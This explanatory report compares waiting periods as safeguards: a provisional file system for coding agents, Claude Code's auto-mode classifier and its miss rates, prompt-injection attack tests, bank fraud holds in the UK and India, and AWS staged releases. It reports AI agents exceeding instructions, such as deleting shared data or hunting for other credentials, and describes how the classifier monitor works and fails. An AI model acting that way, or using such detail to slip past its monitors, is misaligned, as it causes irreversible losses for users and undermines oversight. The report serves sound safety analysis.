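Zhong and colleagues propose asking for approval later instead. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps every change provisional until the user reviews the whole session and commits it. In the reports that showed whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. Noticing quickly was often not enough, because the action had already taken effect. In 40% of the reports that indicated whether the data could be recovered, the user permanently lost some or all of it. In 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as with the ordinary setup, and users had to intervene less.

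YoloFS in effect replaces dozens of short holds with one at the end of the session, when the user can see what changed. Most of the work can continue in the meantime, because the agent sees its own provisional changes. In 11 further tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. The changes from the other three stayed provisional, so the user could still reject them. YoloFS can't undo the copying of a password, so it still asks before the agent reads sensitive files. It also can't recall a message or a payment that has left the computer.

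### How auto mode works

Auto mode keeps the check before each risky action but takes the person out of most of the decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process, which runs in this order:

1. The agent proposes an action. Reading and searching go ahead immediately, and so do edits to files inside the project, because version control (a record of earlier versions) lets the user review them. The user's own narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any program run.
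2. Other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore cannot talk it into approving something.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
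4. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier considers the same information again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. When an agent is running with no user to ask, the process ends.

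A separate program scans web pages, files and other results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions.

This is an adaptive hold. Most actions wait only for a quick check, suspicious ones wait for a slower one, and an agent that keeps proposing blocked actions has to wait for a person. The last step depends on the agent's recent record as well as the action. A person prompted only after several blocks also has a reason to read the prompt, which the testers did not have with their 50 harmless prompts.

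The classifier has to judge whether the user authorized an action, which is harder than recognizing that a command is destructive. For example, a request to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorize an agent to delete the copies that colleagues share. The classifier should also block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching for other credentials. The PocketOS deletion began this way, although the agent there was Cursor, running without auto mode.

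Some protections don't rely on this judgment. Users can write rules that block particular actions in every mode, and even in bypass mode, Claude Code asks by default before running certain commands that would delete critical folders. The classifier's instructions forbid it to approve sending secrets or private code to outsiders, whatever the user has asked for. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

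### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic reported the classifier's error rates at the launch in March. A miss is a dangerous action that the classifier allows, and a false alarm is a harmless action that it blocks.

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
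| Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this because blocking one harmless action in 12 would constantly interrupt long tasks. The slower check blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, and a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from real cases where an agent exceeded its instructions while trying to help. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it.

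Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 actions are dangerous. Auto mode would block 83 of them, along with about 400 harmless actions. A user as attentive as Anthropic's testers would catch 14 and would have to answer 100,000 prompts. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different sets of actions. It also doesn't apply to users who read everything carefully. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for them.

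*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed a much larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported from its own data. The miss rate therefore depends heavily on the kind of work, and Anthropic's figure isn't a reliable guide for an operator who often gives vague instructions.

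Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a two-week project, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve auto mode, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

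Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the controlled experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised them to keep reviewing high-stakes work by hand, so the sessions that could do the most damage to a production system may have been concentrated in the manual group. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often each mode causes harm overall, which also depends on how many of its sessions the safety systems flag.

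### Faster work, and where people still check

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests (proposed code changes) waiting in the morning. With manual approval, the agent would have stopped at its first prompt and waited all night.

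Anthropic also reports that, in organizations that have adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. This probably overstates the mode's effect, because the most enthusiastic users of agents may be both the first to adopt it and the most productive. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the code.

At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of session records included a block by auto mode. False alarms alone could account for that figure, because at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the classifier stops actions that should be stopped, though Vorwerck presents it as evidence of this. One Gusto engineer did say that the blocks he saw were justified.

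Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The same Gusto engineer leaves auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action himself. The Nuro engineer reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These users have arranged for automatic checks on ordinary code and human checks on actions they can't take back. Because they see few prompts, they are more likely to read each one.

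### Why rival tools have different defaults

Approval prompts were still common in April 2026, when Wang and colleagues found them in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined, but the default settings varied widely. The table shows how Zhong and colleagues classified six coding tools, with Claude Code in its manual mode. The two middle columns cover the agent's built-in file tools. A sandbox limits which files a shell command can reach.

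| Tool | Changing project files | Files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses changes | On |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |

Three of the six tools still ask before changing project files, so competition has not simply pushed suppliers to remove delays. The differences look partly technical. The three tools that ask leave the sandbox optional, while Codex and Cursor don't ask but turn the sandbox on. Prompts and sandboxes seem to act as substitutes, although OpenCode has neither by default. Users can bypass sandboxes too. When a command fails inside one, Codex and Cursor offer to run it again outside, and Zhong and colleagues report that repeated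 offers lead users to turn the sandbox off.

Aider, another coding tool, has no sandbox. It is free, open-source software, so pressure to win paying customers probably doesn't explain its permissive default.

Claude Code became popular even though it asked for approval. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 79% of respondents used it often, compared with 59% for Copilot and 50% for Codex. The survey took place in August and September 2026, just as the default was changing, but the typical respondent had already been using agents for a year. Being able to turn the prompts off easily may have kept users who were tired of them from switching to a competitor's tool.

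Competition is more visible in the change to auto mode. Anthropic advertised the gain in output, stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computing, and published a comparison with OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI now offers its own automatic reviewer. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attacks 10 times each, hiding instructions in material the agents would read. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review.

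Most of that difference comes from the models rather than the reviewers, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even in bypass mode. The OpenAI results are better evidence that automatic review helps, because 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without it, more than three times as many as with it. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test, so the current figure may differ.

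Competition probably affected when Anthropic changed the default and how it presented the change. But a quarter of sessions already started in bypass mode, so the company would have had a strong reason to replace the prompts even without competitors.

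## Delays on suspicious and large bank transfers

Makers of coding agents can choose how long their agents wait, but banks have to meet legal deadlines. In the UK, a transfer must normally reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, and it often arrives within seconds. That speed helps criminals who trick people into sending them money. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to three more business days if they suspect fraud. In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, proposed a one-hour hold on most transfers between individuals above ₹10,000 (about $100), suspicious or not. In November it left that hold out of its draft rules.

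### When the victim sends the money

In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into making the payment, for example by posing as a police officer, a bank employee or a relative who needs money urgently. The victim logs in, passes the security checks and confirms the transfer, so the payment looks much like any other to the bank. According to RBI's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), the discussion paper that proposed the hold, most fraud in Indian digital payments now takes this form, and criminals rarely need to break into accounts.

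Instant transfers leave almost no time to notice fraud. The money can arrive while the victim is still on the phone, and the criminal can quickly move it through mule accounts, which are accounts that other people let criminals use. Victims recover little of it. Reported digital payment frauds in India rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and their value rose from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion.

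Holding these payments is harder than holding a deletion, because the victim, who is best placed to cancel, believes the payment is right and may have the criminal on the phone giving reasons not to check. Waiting helps only if the victim escapes that influence or someone else steps in.

### The UK's hold on suspicious payments

According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a UK bank may use the extra time only if, by the end of the next business day, it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment. The bank must also need more time to question the customer or a third party, and it may not hold the payment for longer than necessary. The minister who announced the plan said that banks could use the time to reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell", as quoted in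 EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*.

The bank must also tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges, according to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). Under the draft version of HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the bank was liable for these even if it never sent the money.

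Most descriptions give the limit as 72 hours. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an official review of the government's cost-benefit analysis, gives it as three business days. If so, when a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, which is normally due by the end of Friday, the bank could hold it until the end of the following Wednesday. A weekend therefore doesn't use up the time for checking, whereas it can with Railway's 48-hour delay.

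This is an adaptive hold, because it begins only when there is evidence against a particular payment and ends when the bank decides whether to send it. The government expected fraud alerts on 0.04% to 0.24% of payments, so almost all customers would see no change. But the hold depends entirely on the bank's suspicion, so a fraudulent payment that looks ordinary is not delayed. Since many transfers leave within seconds, the bank usually has to become suspicious before it sends the money.

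### India's one-hour proposal

RBI proposed delaying payments of more than ₹10,000 between accounts held by individuals, sole proprietors or partnerships, even if nothing about the payment looked suspicious. The payer's bank would take the money out provisionally and wait an hour before passing it on. The payer could cancel during that hour for any reason. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would also explain its concern and ask the payer to confirm.

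RBI gives two reasons for choosing an hour. The first is that scams depend on urgency and constant pressure, which a pause may break. The second is the "golden hour" principle in fraud management, that the first hour or so after a fraudulent payment is critical for stopping the money from disappearing. But that principle is about how fast criminals move money, so it is little guide to how fast victims realize what has happened. The paper doesn't show what share of victims realize within a given time, or compare an hour with 30 minutes or a day. RBI instead asks respondents whether an hour is reasonable.

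The evidence for the ₹10,000 threshold is better. Transfers above that amount make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the value. If the same shares apply to the 2025 totals, the average loss is about ₹179,000 above the threshold and ₹2,200 below it. Most Indian digital payments go through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), an instant payment system, and Outlook Business' *Banks pitch Yes/No alert for risky UPI payments to fight frauds* cites an estimate that only about 2% of UPI payments exceed ₹10,000. A tiered hold based on this threshold would therefore spare about 49 in 50 UPI payments and still cover nearly all the money lost to reported fraud.

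These figures also allow a rough estimate of the hour's value. UPI carries 23.66 billion payments a month, so 2% comes to about 5.7 billion a year. If these included all the reported frauds above the threshold, about one in 4,500 would be fraudulent, and the average expected loss would be ₹40 a payment. A hold that prevented a quarter of this loss would save ₹10, or about 10 cents, per payment. An hour's delay would hardly matter to someone paying next week's rent, but it could leave a used-car buyer waiting with the seller for the money to arrive.

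The ₹40 estimate could be too high, because some of the frauds went through other payment systems, or too low, because many of the 5.7 billion payments went to merchants, whom RBI planned to exempt.

RBI proposed several exemptions:

- Payments to merchants would go through immediately, because banks and payment companies vet merchants before they can accept payments, and buyers can usually dispute a charge afterward.
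- Recurring payments and checks would also be exempt.
- Payers could put somebody they pay regularly on a list of trusted payees, or exempt a single urgent transfer.

The merchant exemption would not have covered every shop. Many small shops have no business account and take payments through a QR code linked to the owner's personal savings account. An expensive purchase there looks to the bank like a transfer between two individuals, so some of these shops would have had to wait an hour for their money.

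### Objections to the hour

A criminal who can talk somebody into sending money can probably talk them into exempting the payment from the delay. RBI lists this among the drawbacks of its proposal. Moneylife's *RBI's Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) points out that criminals already persuade victims to add them as payees in advance, so the later transfer looks routine.

They could also split a transfer into amounts below the threshold. The average large loss of ₹179,000 would take 18 transfers of just under ₹10,000. Moneylife notes that RBI is developing a fraud detection platform that may recognize such patterns. A simpler remedy would be to apply the threshold to the total a customer sends to a new payee in a day.

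An hour is also too short for some scams. In a "digital arrest", criminals posing as police officers convince victims that they are under investigation and control them by phone or video for hours or days. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) reports more than 21,900 such complaints between January and August 2026, involving over ₹6.47 billion, or about ₹295,000 each. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, raised a similar objection about investment fraud. A victim may keep believing in a fake investment for weeks, and no practical hold on a payment would last that long.

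Bansal (2026), who formerly ran RBI's innovation hub, argues in *Don't Build Speed Bumps on India's Digital Expressway* that a delay doesn't address the underlying problems of weak identity checks and mule accounts. The discussion paper did contain a separate measure against mule accounts. The bank would limit the money coming into an account to ₹2.5 million a year or less, unless it had verified that the customer needed to receive more. Anything above the limit would appear in the account, but the customer could not spend it until the bank was satisfied that it was genuine. After 30 days without a satisfactory explanation, the bank would send it back. This hold is much longer than the one-hour delay and, unlike that delay, returns the money to the payer by default.

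Rediff's *RBI UPI Delay Plan Gets Banker Backing* (2026) found that bankers broadly accepted the idea of a delay but wanted a threshold of ₹25,000 or more. This would probably lose little protection. According to RBI's figures, nearly 92% of the value of reported fraud is in transfers above ₹50,000, so a ₹25,000 threshold would still cover between 92% and 98.5%. The bankers' main worry was cost, because UPI's systems pass payments on immediately and would need a redesign and more storage to hold millions of them.

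Some major banks later proposed an adaptive version, according to Outlook Business. They feared that a blanket delay would push people back to cash to avoid it, and banks can't monitor cash payments. Under their plan, the payer would get a yes-or-no prompt only for unusual payments, such as one at 2 a.m., one to a new payee or one to a recently opened account. Answering "yes" would release the money within seconds, and "no" would cancel the payment. If the payer didn't answer, the payment would go through after an hour.

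This would delay far fewer honest payments but lose much of the benefit of waiting. A victim who has just confirmed a transfer under pressure is likely to confirm it again, especially if the criminal has warned them to expect the prompt. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though nobody was urging them to. A prompt that the payer could answer only after 15 minutes would give the pressure some time to wear off.

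### What India decided

RBI published draft rules on November 23, 2026. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports that they contain neither the one-hour hold nor the limit on incoming money. The draft follows public feedback on the discussion paper, so objections from banks and the payments corporation probably contributed to these omissions. The draft is open for comment until December 14, and most of it would take effect on July 1, 2027.

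The draft instead gives customers more ways to restrict their own accounts. They could turn off a payment channel, set limits for each payment, payee or day, and use a "stop switch" to block all further payments. These limits can reduce a loss, but they don't add time to notice it. The stop switch helps only once somebody is suspicious, and it can't recover a payment already sent.

One waiting time remains as a deadline for approval. According to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), customers could name a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount they choose, and the bank would cancel any that person didn't approve within an hour. This is better protection than asking the victim again, because the criminal is probably not pressuring the trusted person. But the scheme is voluntary, and it doesn't apply to UPI, which a banker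 quoted by Rediff says carries nearly 90% of transactions.

According to RBI, banks in Singapore must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer sets up digital banking on a new device, resets important login details or makes a first transfer to a new payee. During that time, the bank may suspend or limit outgoing payments. The wait gives the owner of a hijacked account a chance to notice, but RBI reports no figures on how much fraud it prevents.

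| Design | What starts the wait | Length | If nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulations, 2024 | The bank suspects fraud | Up to 3 extra business days | The bank decides |
| RBI proposal, April 2026 | A transfer above ₹10,000, with exemptions | 1 hour | The payment goes through |
| Indian banks' alternative | An unusual transfer that the payer hasn't confirmed | Up to 1 hour | The payment goes through |
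| Singapore | A new device, new login details or a new payee | At least 12 hours | The restriction ends |
| RBI draft, November 2026 | A transfer above the customer's own limit, if they have named a trusted person | Up to 1 hour | The bank cancels the payment |

### Have the UK's delays worked?

The UK government's cost-benefit analysis forecast a net benefit of £87.7 million from the new power. Of this, £86.3 million was money that banks would no longer have to refund to fraud victims. The rest was the excess, a charge of up to £100 that banks can deduct from a victim's refund.

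The estimated yearly saving to businesses fell from £33.1 million to £9.3 million, mostly because the first version contained a spreadsheet error that greatly overstated the number of fraud alerts. The corrected estimate is still uncertain, with a plausible range of £3.0 million to £18.2 million. It also leaves out most of the banks' costs, such as new software and calls to customers, because the industry had not supplied reliable data.

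Those costs could matter because the saving per alert is small. The central estimate assumes alerts on 0.12% of payments, or about 8 million a year if the government's counts are annual. On that basis, the saving is a little over £1 an alert, which would not cover a phone call to every customer concerned. But banks don't have to delay every payment that triggers an alert, and the Regulatory Policy Committee accepted that they would use the power only where it was financially worthwhile for them.

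The analysis compared the three-day limit only with leaving the law as it was, so it gives no reason to prefer three days to one or five. The committee said the analysis should have covered other lengths and conditions.

There is still no public count of how often banks use the power. In June 2026, a member of Parliament asked how effective the regulations had been. Blake (2026), answering for the Treasury in *Payments*, said that each bank decides case by case whether to delay a payment. The Treasury discusses the policy with the Financial Conduct Authority, the responsible regulator, but collects no data on it.

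Fraud losses have fallen since the power took effect. In July 2026 the Payment Systems Regulator published an independent evaluation of the UK's APP fraud policies. The evaluation found that losses through Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year (as reported by Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

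The evaluation attributes these changes to a different policy, a requirement that banks reimburse most victims of APP fraud. That requirement and the power to delay payments both began in October 2024, so comparing losses before and after that month can't separate their effects. The government's forecast saving from delays, £9.3 million a year, is about an eighth of the £73 million, and the forecast's range runs from 4% to a quarter. The two figures use different prices and don't measure quite the same thing, so the comparison shows only that delays were unlikely to explain most of the fall.

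The effects of compulsory reimbursement and payment delays also overlap, because a bank that has to refund victims has more reason to hold a suspicious payment. Some of the benefit of reimbursement may therefore have come from delays. A researcher could begin to separate the two effects by comparing banks that face the same reimbursement rule but differ in how often they delay suspicious payments. Each bank would have to report how many payments it held, for how long, and how many of them turned out to be fraudulent.

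### Why a bank may not want to wait alone

If one bank holds large transfers and its rivals don't, some of its customers will switch banks, because they notice every delay but seldom notice a fraud that the delay prevented. If victims bear their own losses, the bank loses business to save its customers money and gets little in return.

The basic rule for hold length can include this pressure. L becomes only the part of the loss that the bank has to pay, and the delay cost c includes the customers it expects to lose. In the earlier example, each hour of delay to a $10,000 transfer costs $2. The table shows the best hold for the bank if it also loses $8 of business an hour by delaying payments when other banks don't.

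| Share of the loss the bank bears | Best hold if it delays alone | Best hold if every bank delays |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Half | 54 minutes | 7.3 hours |
| All | 3.7 hours | 10.1 hours |

The dollar figures are invented, but they show why a common rule and liability have different effects. A common rule removes the disadvantage of being slower than rivals, but it doesn't give a bank with no liability any reason of its own to wait. That bank would do only what the rule required and might make exemptions very easy to use. Liability gives the bank a reason to wait, but while its competitors remain fast, it will choose a shorter hold than it would if they waited too.

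The UK's power to delay payments permits banks to wait but doesn't require them to, so it is not a common rule in this sense. It removes a legal obstacle to waiting but not the competitive one. The reimbursement requirement gives banks a motive to wait. It applies to all the banks and payment firms in its scope and divides the cost of fraud between the sender's bank and the recipient's, so neither can ignore it. The duty to pay interest and charges on a delayed payment should discourage needless holds. The Regulatory Policy Committee rated the government's discussion of wider effects as weak, partly because it had not addressed competition.

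India's April proposal would have applied to every bank, so no bank would have lost customers to a faster one, though banks would still have faced competition from cash. A banker quoted by Rediff argued that because banks will have to compensate victims, the hold would be worthwhile even if it reduced fraud by only 20% to 30%.

The November draft drops the common delay but makes banks liable in more situations. According to MK's *RBI draft*, a wider definition of negligence would apply from January 1, 2027. Business Standard lists some of the failures it covers, such as not sending transaction alerts, responding slowly to complaints or not applying the limits that a customer has set. A bank that avoided these failures might still owe nothing to a customer who fell for a scam, so the definition gives banks less reason to hold suspicious payments than the UK's reimbursement requirement does.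 India's Supreme Court went further in a recent digital arrest case, urging banks to suspend transfers that don't fit a customer's past behavior and to compensate victims when poor checks contribute to the loss.

India also has a compensation scheme for small frauds. NewsDrum's *RBI proposes stronger safeguards for customers in digital banking frauds* reports that under the March draft, the central bank would pay part of the compensation and aim to move more of the cost to banks after a year. While the central bank pays a share, each bank saves less by preventing a fraud. Most small frauds would have fallen below the ₹10,000 threshold anyway.

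### Payments started by AI agents

None of these provisions specifically addresses payments that AI agents start. RBI's discussion paper doesn't mention them. *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (Evans and Patel, 2024) quotes the UK rule's condition that the payment must follow "fraud or dishonesty". If an agent misreads an invoice and sends an honest supplier ten times the right amount, nobody has been dishonest, so the bank gets no extra time. If the agent pays a fake invoice or obeys instructions that a criminal has hidden in an email, the rule probably applies, provided the bank becomes suspicious in time.

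India's one-hour delay would have let the payer cancel for any reason, including an agent's honest mistake. But it applied only to individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships, so it would not have covered an agent paying bills for an incorporated company. Payments to merchants and recurring payments were also exempt, and those probably include much of what people would ask an agent to pay.

The reasoning behind the one-hour delay also fits agents poorly. A person may calm down after a phone call ends, but an agent that has misread an invoice usually won't reconsider unless something prompts it to, so somebody else has to check the payment during the hour. An agent that can operate the customer's banking app may also be able to answer the bank's confirmation prompt or add a payee to the trusted list. When a bank holds an agent's payment, it should therefore send its questions to a person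 through a channel the agent can't use.

The trusted person is the Indian measure that comes closest to this. A customer could give an agent access to an account, set a low limit and have a relative approve anything larger. The transfer would be canceled if the relative didn't respond within an hour. Many purchases would be unprotected because UPI and merchant payments are excluded. The customer could also use the stop switch to halt an agent that kept making mistakes, but recurring payments the agent had already set up would continue.

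Banks would also need to adjust the warning signs they look for. A payment at 2 a.m. is unusual for most people but normal for an agent working overnight. If banks judge agents by human habits, they will raise many false alarms, and customers will look for ways to avoid the checks. An agent's own payment history would be a better guide, although a new agent doesn't have one.

The largest gap is in liability for an agent's honest mistakes. The UK's reimbursement requirement covers only fraud, so a bank loses nothing from these mistakes and has little financial reason to delay the payment. Unless a contract provides otherwise, the customer is likely to bear the loss. A company that sells payment agents is then in the same position as a bank that delays alone, because a hold makes its product look slower than its rivals' and mostly saves other people's money. Making suppliers pay for some of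 their agents' mistakes would give them a reason to hold risky payments, and a minimum hold for all suppliers would keep careful ones from losing customers to faster rivals.

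## Amazon's waits between stages of a software release

A software change, unlike a bank transfer, can go to a few customers first while everyone else waits. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, releases changes to its services this way, and its engineers call the wait between one group of customers and the next "bake time". In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon's retail business added a different kind of delay to its most important systems by requiring a second person to review each change.

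### How a staged release works

Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, described the practice in June 2020 in *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, which AWS (2021) included in a submission to NIST, the US standards agency. AWS groups its data centers into regions around the world and divides each region into zones so that a failure in one zone need not affect the others. At the time, it had 24 regions and 76 zones.

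A colleague reviews every change, and normally no person looks at it again before customers use it. Software tests the new version and then releases it in waves. Each wave begins with a single machine, which handles at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone. The software waits at least an hour before updating the remaining machines, one zone at a time within each region. The table follows Liguori's sample plan, applied to 24 regions.

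| Wave | Regions updated | Regions still on the old version | Minimum wait afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, with few requests | 23 | 12 hours |
| 2 | 1, with many requests | 22 | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 to 4 hours |

During each wait, the software monitors an alarm that combines measurements such as the share of requests that fail, the time each request takes and processor load. If the alarm goes off, the software restores the previous version, often before the on-call engineer has started to respond. The single machine needs its own alarm because its failures might not set off the general one. If it handles 10% of the requests and fails on 5% of those, the region's failure rate rises by only half a percentage point.

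The minimum waits in the table, including an hour for the single machine in each wave, total 25 to 33 hours. A typical release takes four or five business days because individual zones and regions have further waits, and AWS avoids starting a release at night, on weekends or on holidays. Many teams also rule out Fridays and late afternoons, since some faults take hours to appear and the engineer on call responds more slowly outside working hours.

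AWS exposes the first customers to the new version immediately, while everyone else waits to see what happens. Some exposure of this kind seems unavoidable. Brooker (2022), another AWS engineer, argues that testing will miss some flaws in new software because the real world is "more complex and weirder" than any testing program. Staging also avoids the free-rider problem with package cooldowns, because AWS decides who goes first and watches them closely.

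The alarm catches only errors that affect one of its measurements. A new version that responds quickly but with the wrong price looks healthy unless a test checks the price. AWS therefore runs continuous tests that use each service as a customer would. Restoring the old version can't recall an email that the new one sent, so before reviewers approve a change, AWS asks them to consider whether the team could safely reverse it.

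### Why the first wait is the longest

AWS makes the early waits longest because it knows least about the change then. Suppose that 5% of changes are harmful and that deployment to the first region reveals four-fifths of the harmful ones within 12 hours. Only about 1% of the changes that pass are harmful, so the next wait can prevent about a fifth as much expected loss. In the example of the $10,000 transfer, cutting the expected loss from $100 to $20 shortens the best hold from about 10 hours to less than four.

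Each wave also leaves fewer regions to protect. Finding a problem after the first wave spares 23 regions, but by the end of the fifth the release has reached them all. The last wait is still useful because the software can automatically restore the old version if a problem appears.

The amount of traffic matters too. AWS starts in a quiet region to limit the number of customers a bad change can harm, but errors take longer to surface there. The second region is busy, so customers are likely to use every part of the new code within a short time. A second wait is worthwhile because the busy region can reveal errors that even a well-chosen wait in the quiet one would miss.

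Liguori gives no calculation for the 12 hours and describes the pattern as a balance that AWS found in practice. Larger and more critical services wait longer.

### Counting requests instead of hours

As well as waiting a set time, an AWS release has to wait until customers have used the new version a certain number of times. Liguori's example is a minimum of 100 requests to the function that creates new items.

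If a fault affects a share q of requests at random, the chance that it appears at least once in n requests is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for three faults.

| Share of requests affected | After 20 requests | After 100 requests | After 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 46% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

If a service receives 200 requests an hour and the machine running the new version handles 20 of them, a one-hour wait has only a 46% chance of revealing a fault that affects 3% of requests. At a service with 10,000 requests an hour, the machine handles 1,000, and the same wait is almost certain to reveal the fault. Waiting until the new version has handled 100 requests gives a 95% chance of revealing it at either service, which takes five hours at the quiet one and six minutes at the busy one.

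With r requests an hour, the mean detection time is 1/(qr) hours, which is 100 minutes at the quiet service and two minutes at the busy one. A fixed one-hour hold is therefore too short for the quiet service and probably longer than necessary for the busy one. Counting requests adjusts the wait to each service's traffic without anyone estimating the detection time.

One hundred requests is still a low minimum, because a fault that affects one request in 1,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing among them. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 requests. Even if the fault appears, a single failed request may not set off an alarm. The requests also have to be varied, because 100 from the same customer may all use the same part of the code. It makes sense to keep a minimum number of hours too, because some faults depend on time rather than use, such as a program gradually running out of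 memory.

An operator could apply the same rule to an agent that performs many similar actions. An agent correcting 10,000 customer records could change 100, wait until staff or other programs had used most of those, and continue only if nothing had gone wrong. The method doesn't help with a single large payment, which has no small first stage.

### Idle waiting and urgent changes

AWS's *Going faster with continuous delivery* describes an internal study, more than ten years earlier, which found that a finished piece of code took 16 days on average to reach customers. Building and releasing it took less than an hour. For almost 14 days, the code waited for somebody to start the build, run the tests or carry out the release, and this wait provided no evidence about whether the code worked. Amazon automated these steps. In the process that Liguori describes, software measures the new version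 throughout the bake time, so that wait does provide evidence.

Some changes, such as a security fix or a repair during an outage, can't wait four or five days. AWS can shorten the bake times for these, but only after its principal engineers, who are among its most experienced, examine the change, its urgency and its risks. The change still goes through every stage, while the team watches it closely and keeps other changes to a minimum. This is stricter than the exemptions in most package managers, which let a security fix skip the cooldown without anyone's approval.

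The wait can also grow because the software checks for active alarms before each stage, both in the team's own systems and across the company, and normally delays the release if it finds one.

Newer accounts describe much the same method. In a talk summarized in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, engineers from S3, Amazon's file storage service, described releasing changes in stages to millions of servers in 39 regions. AWS's current guidance still lists not releasing to several zones of a region at once among its most important rules. AWS now offers bake time to its customers too. *Amazon ECS canary deployments*, its guide to releasing programs that run on its servers, lists bake time as one of the phases.

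### The retail outages of March 2026

On March 5, 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices and account details. Amazon attributed the failure to an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents in a week.

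Amazon prepared an internal document for a meeting about the outages on March 10. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw both versions and reported that this reference was deleted before the meeting. It also quoted a briefing note that listed new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards among the contributing factors.

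Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools, and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki. Amazon calls this a user error and says its systems let the error affect more than it should have.

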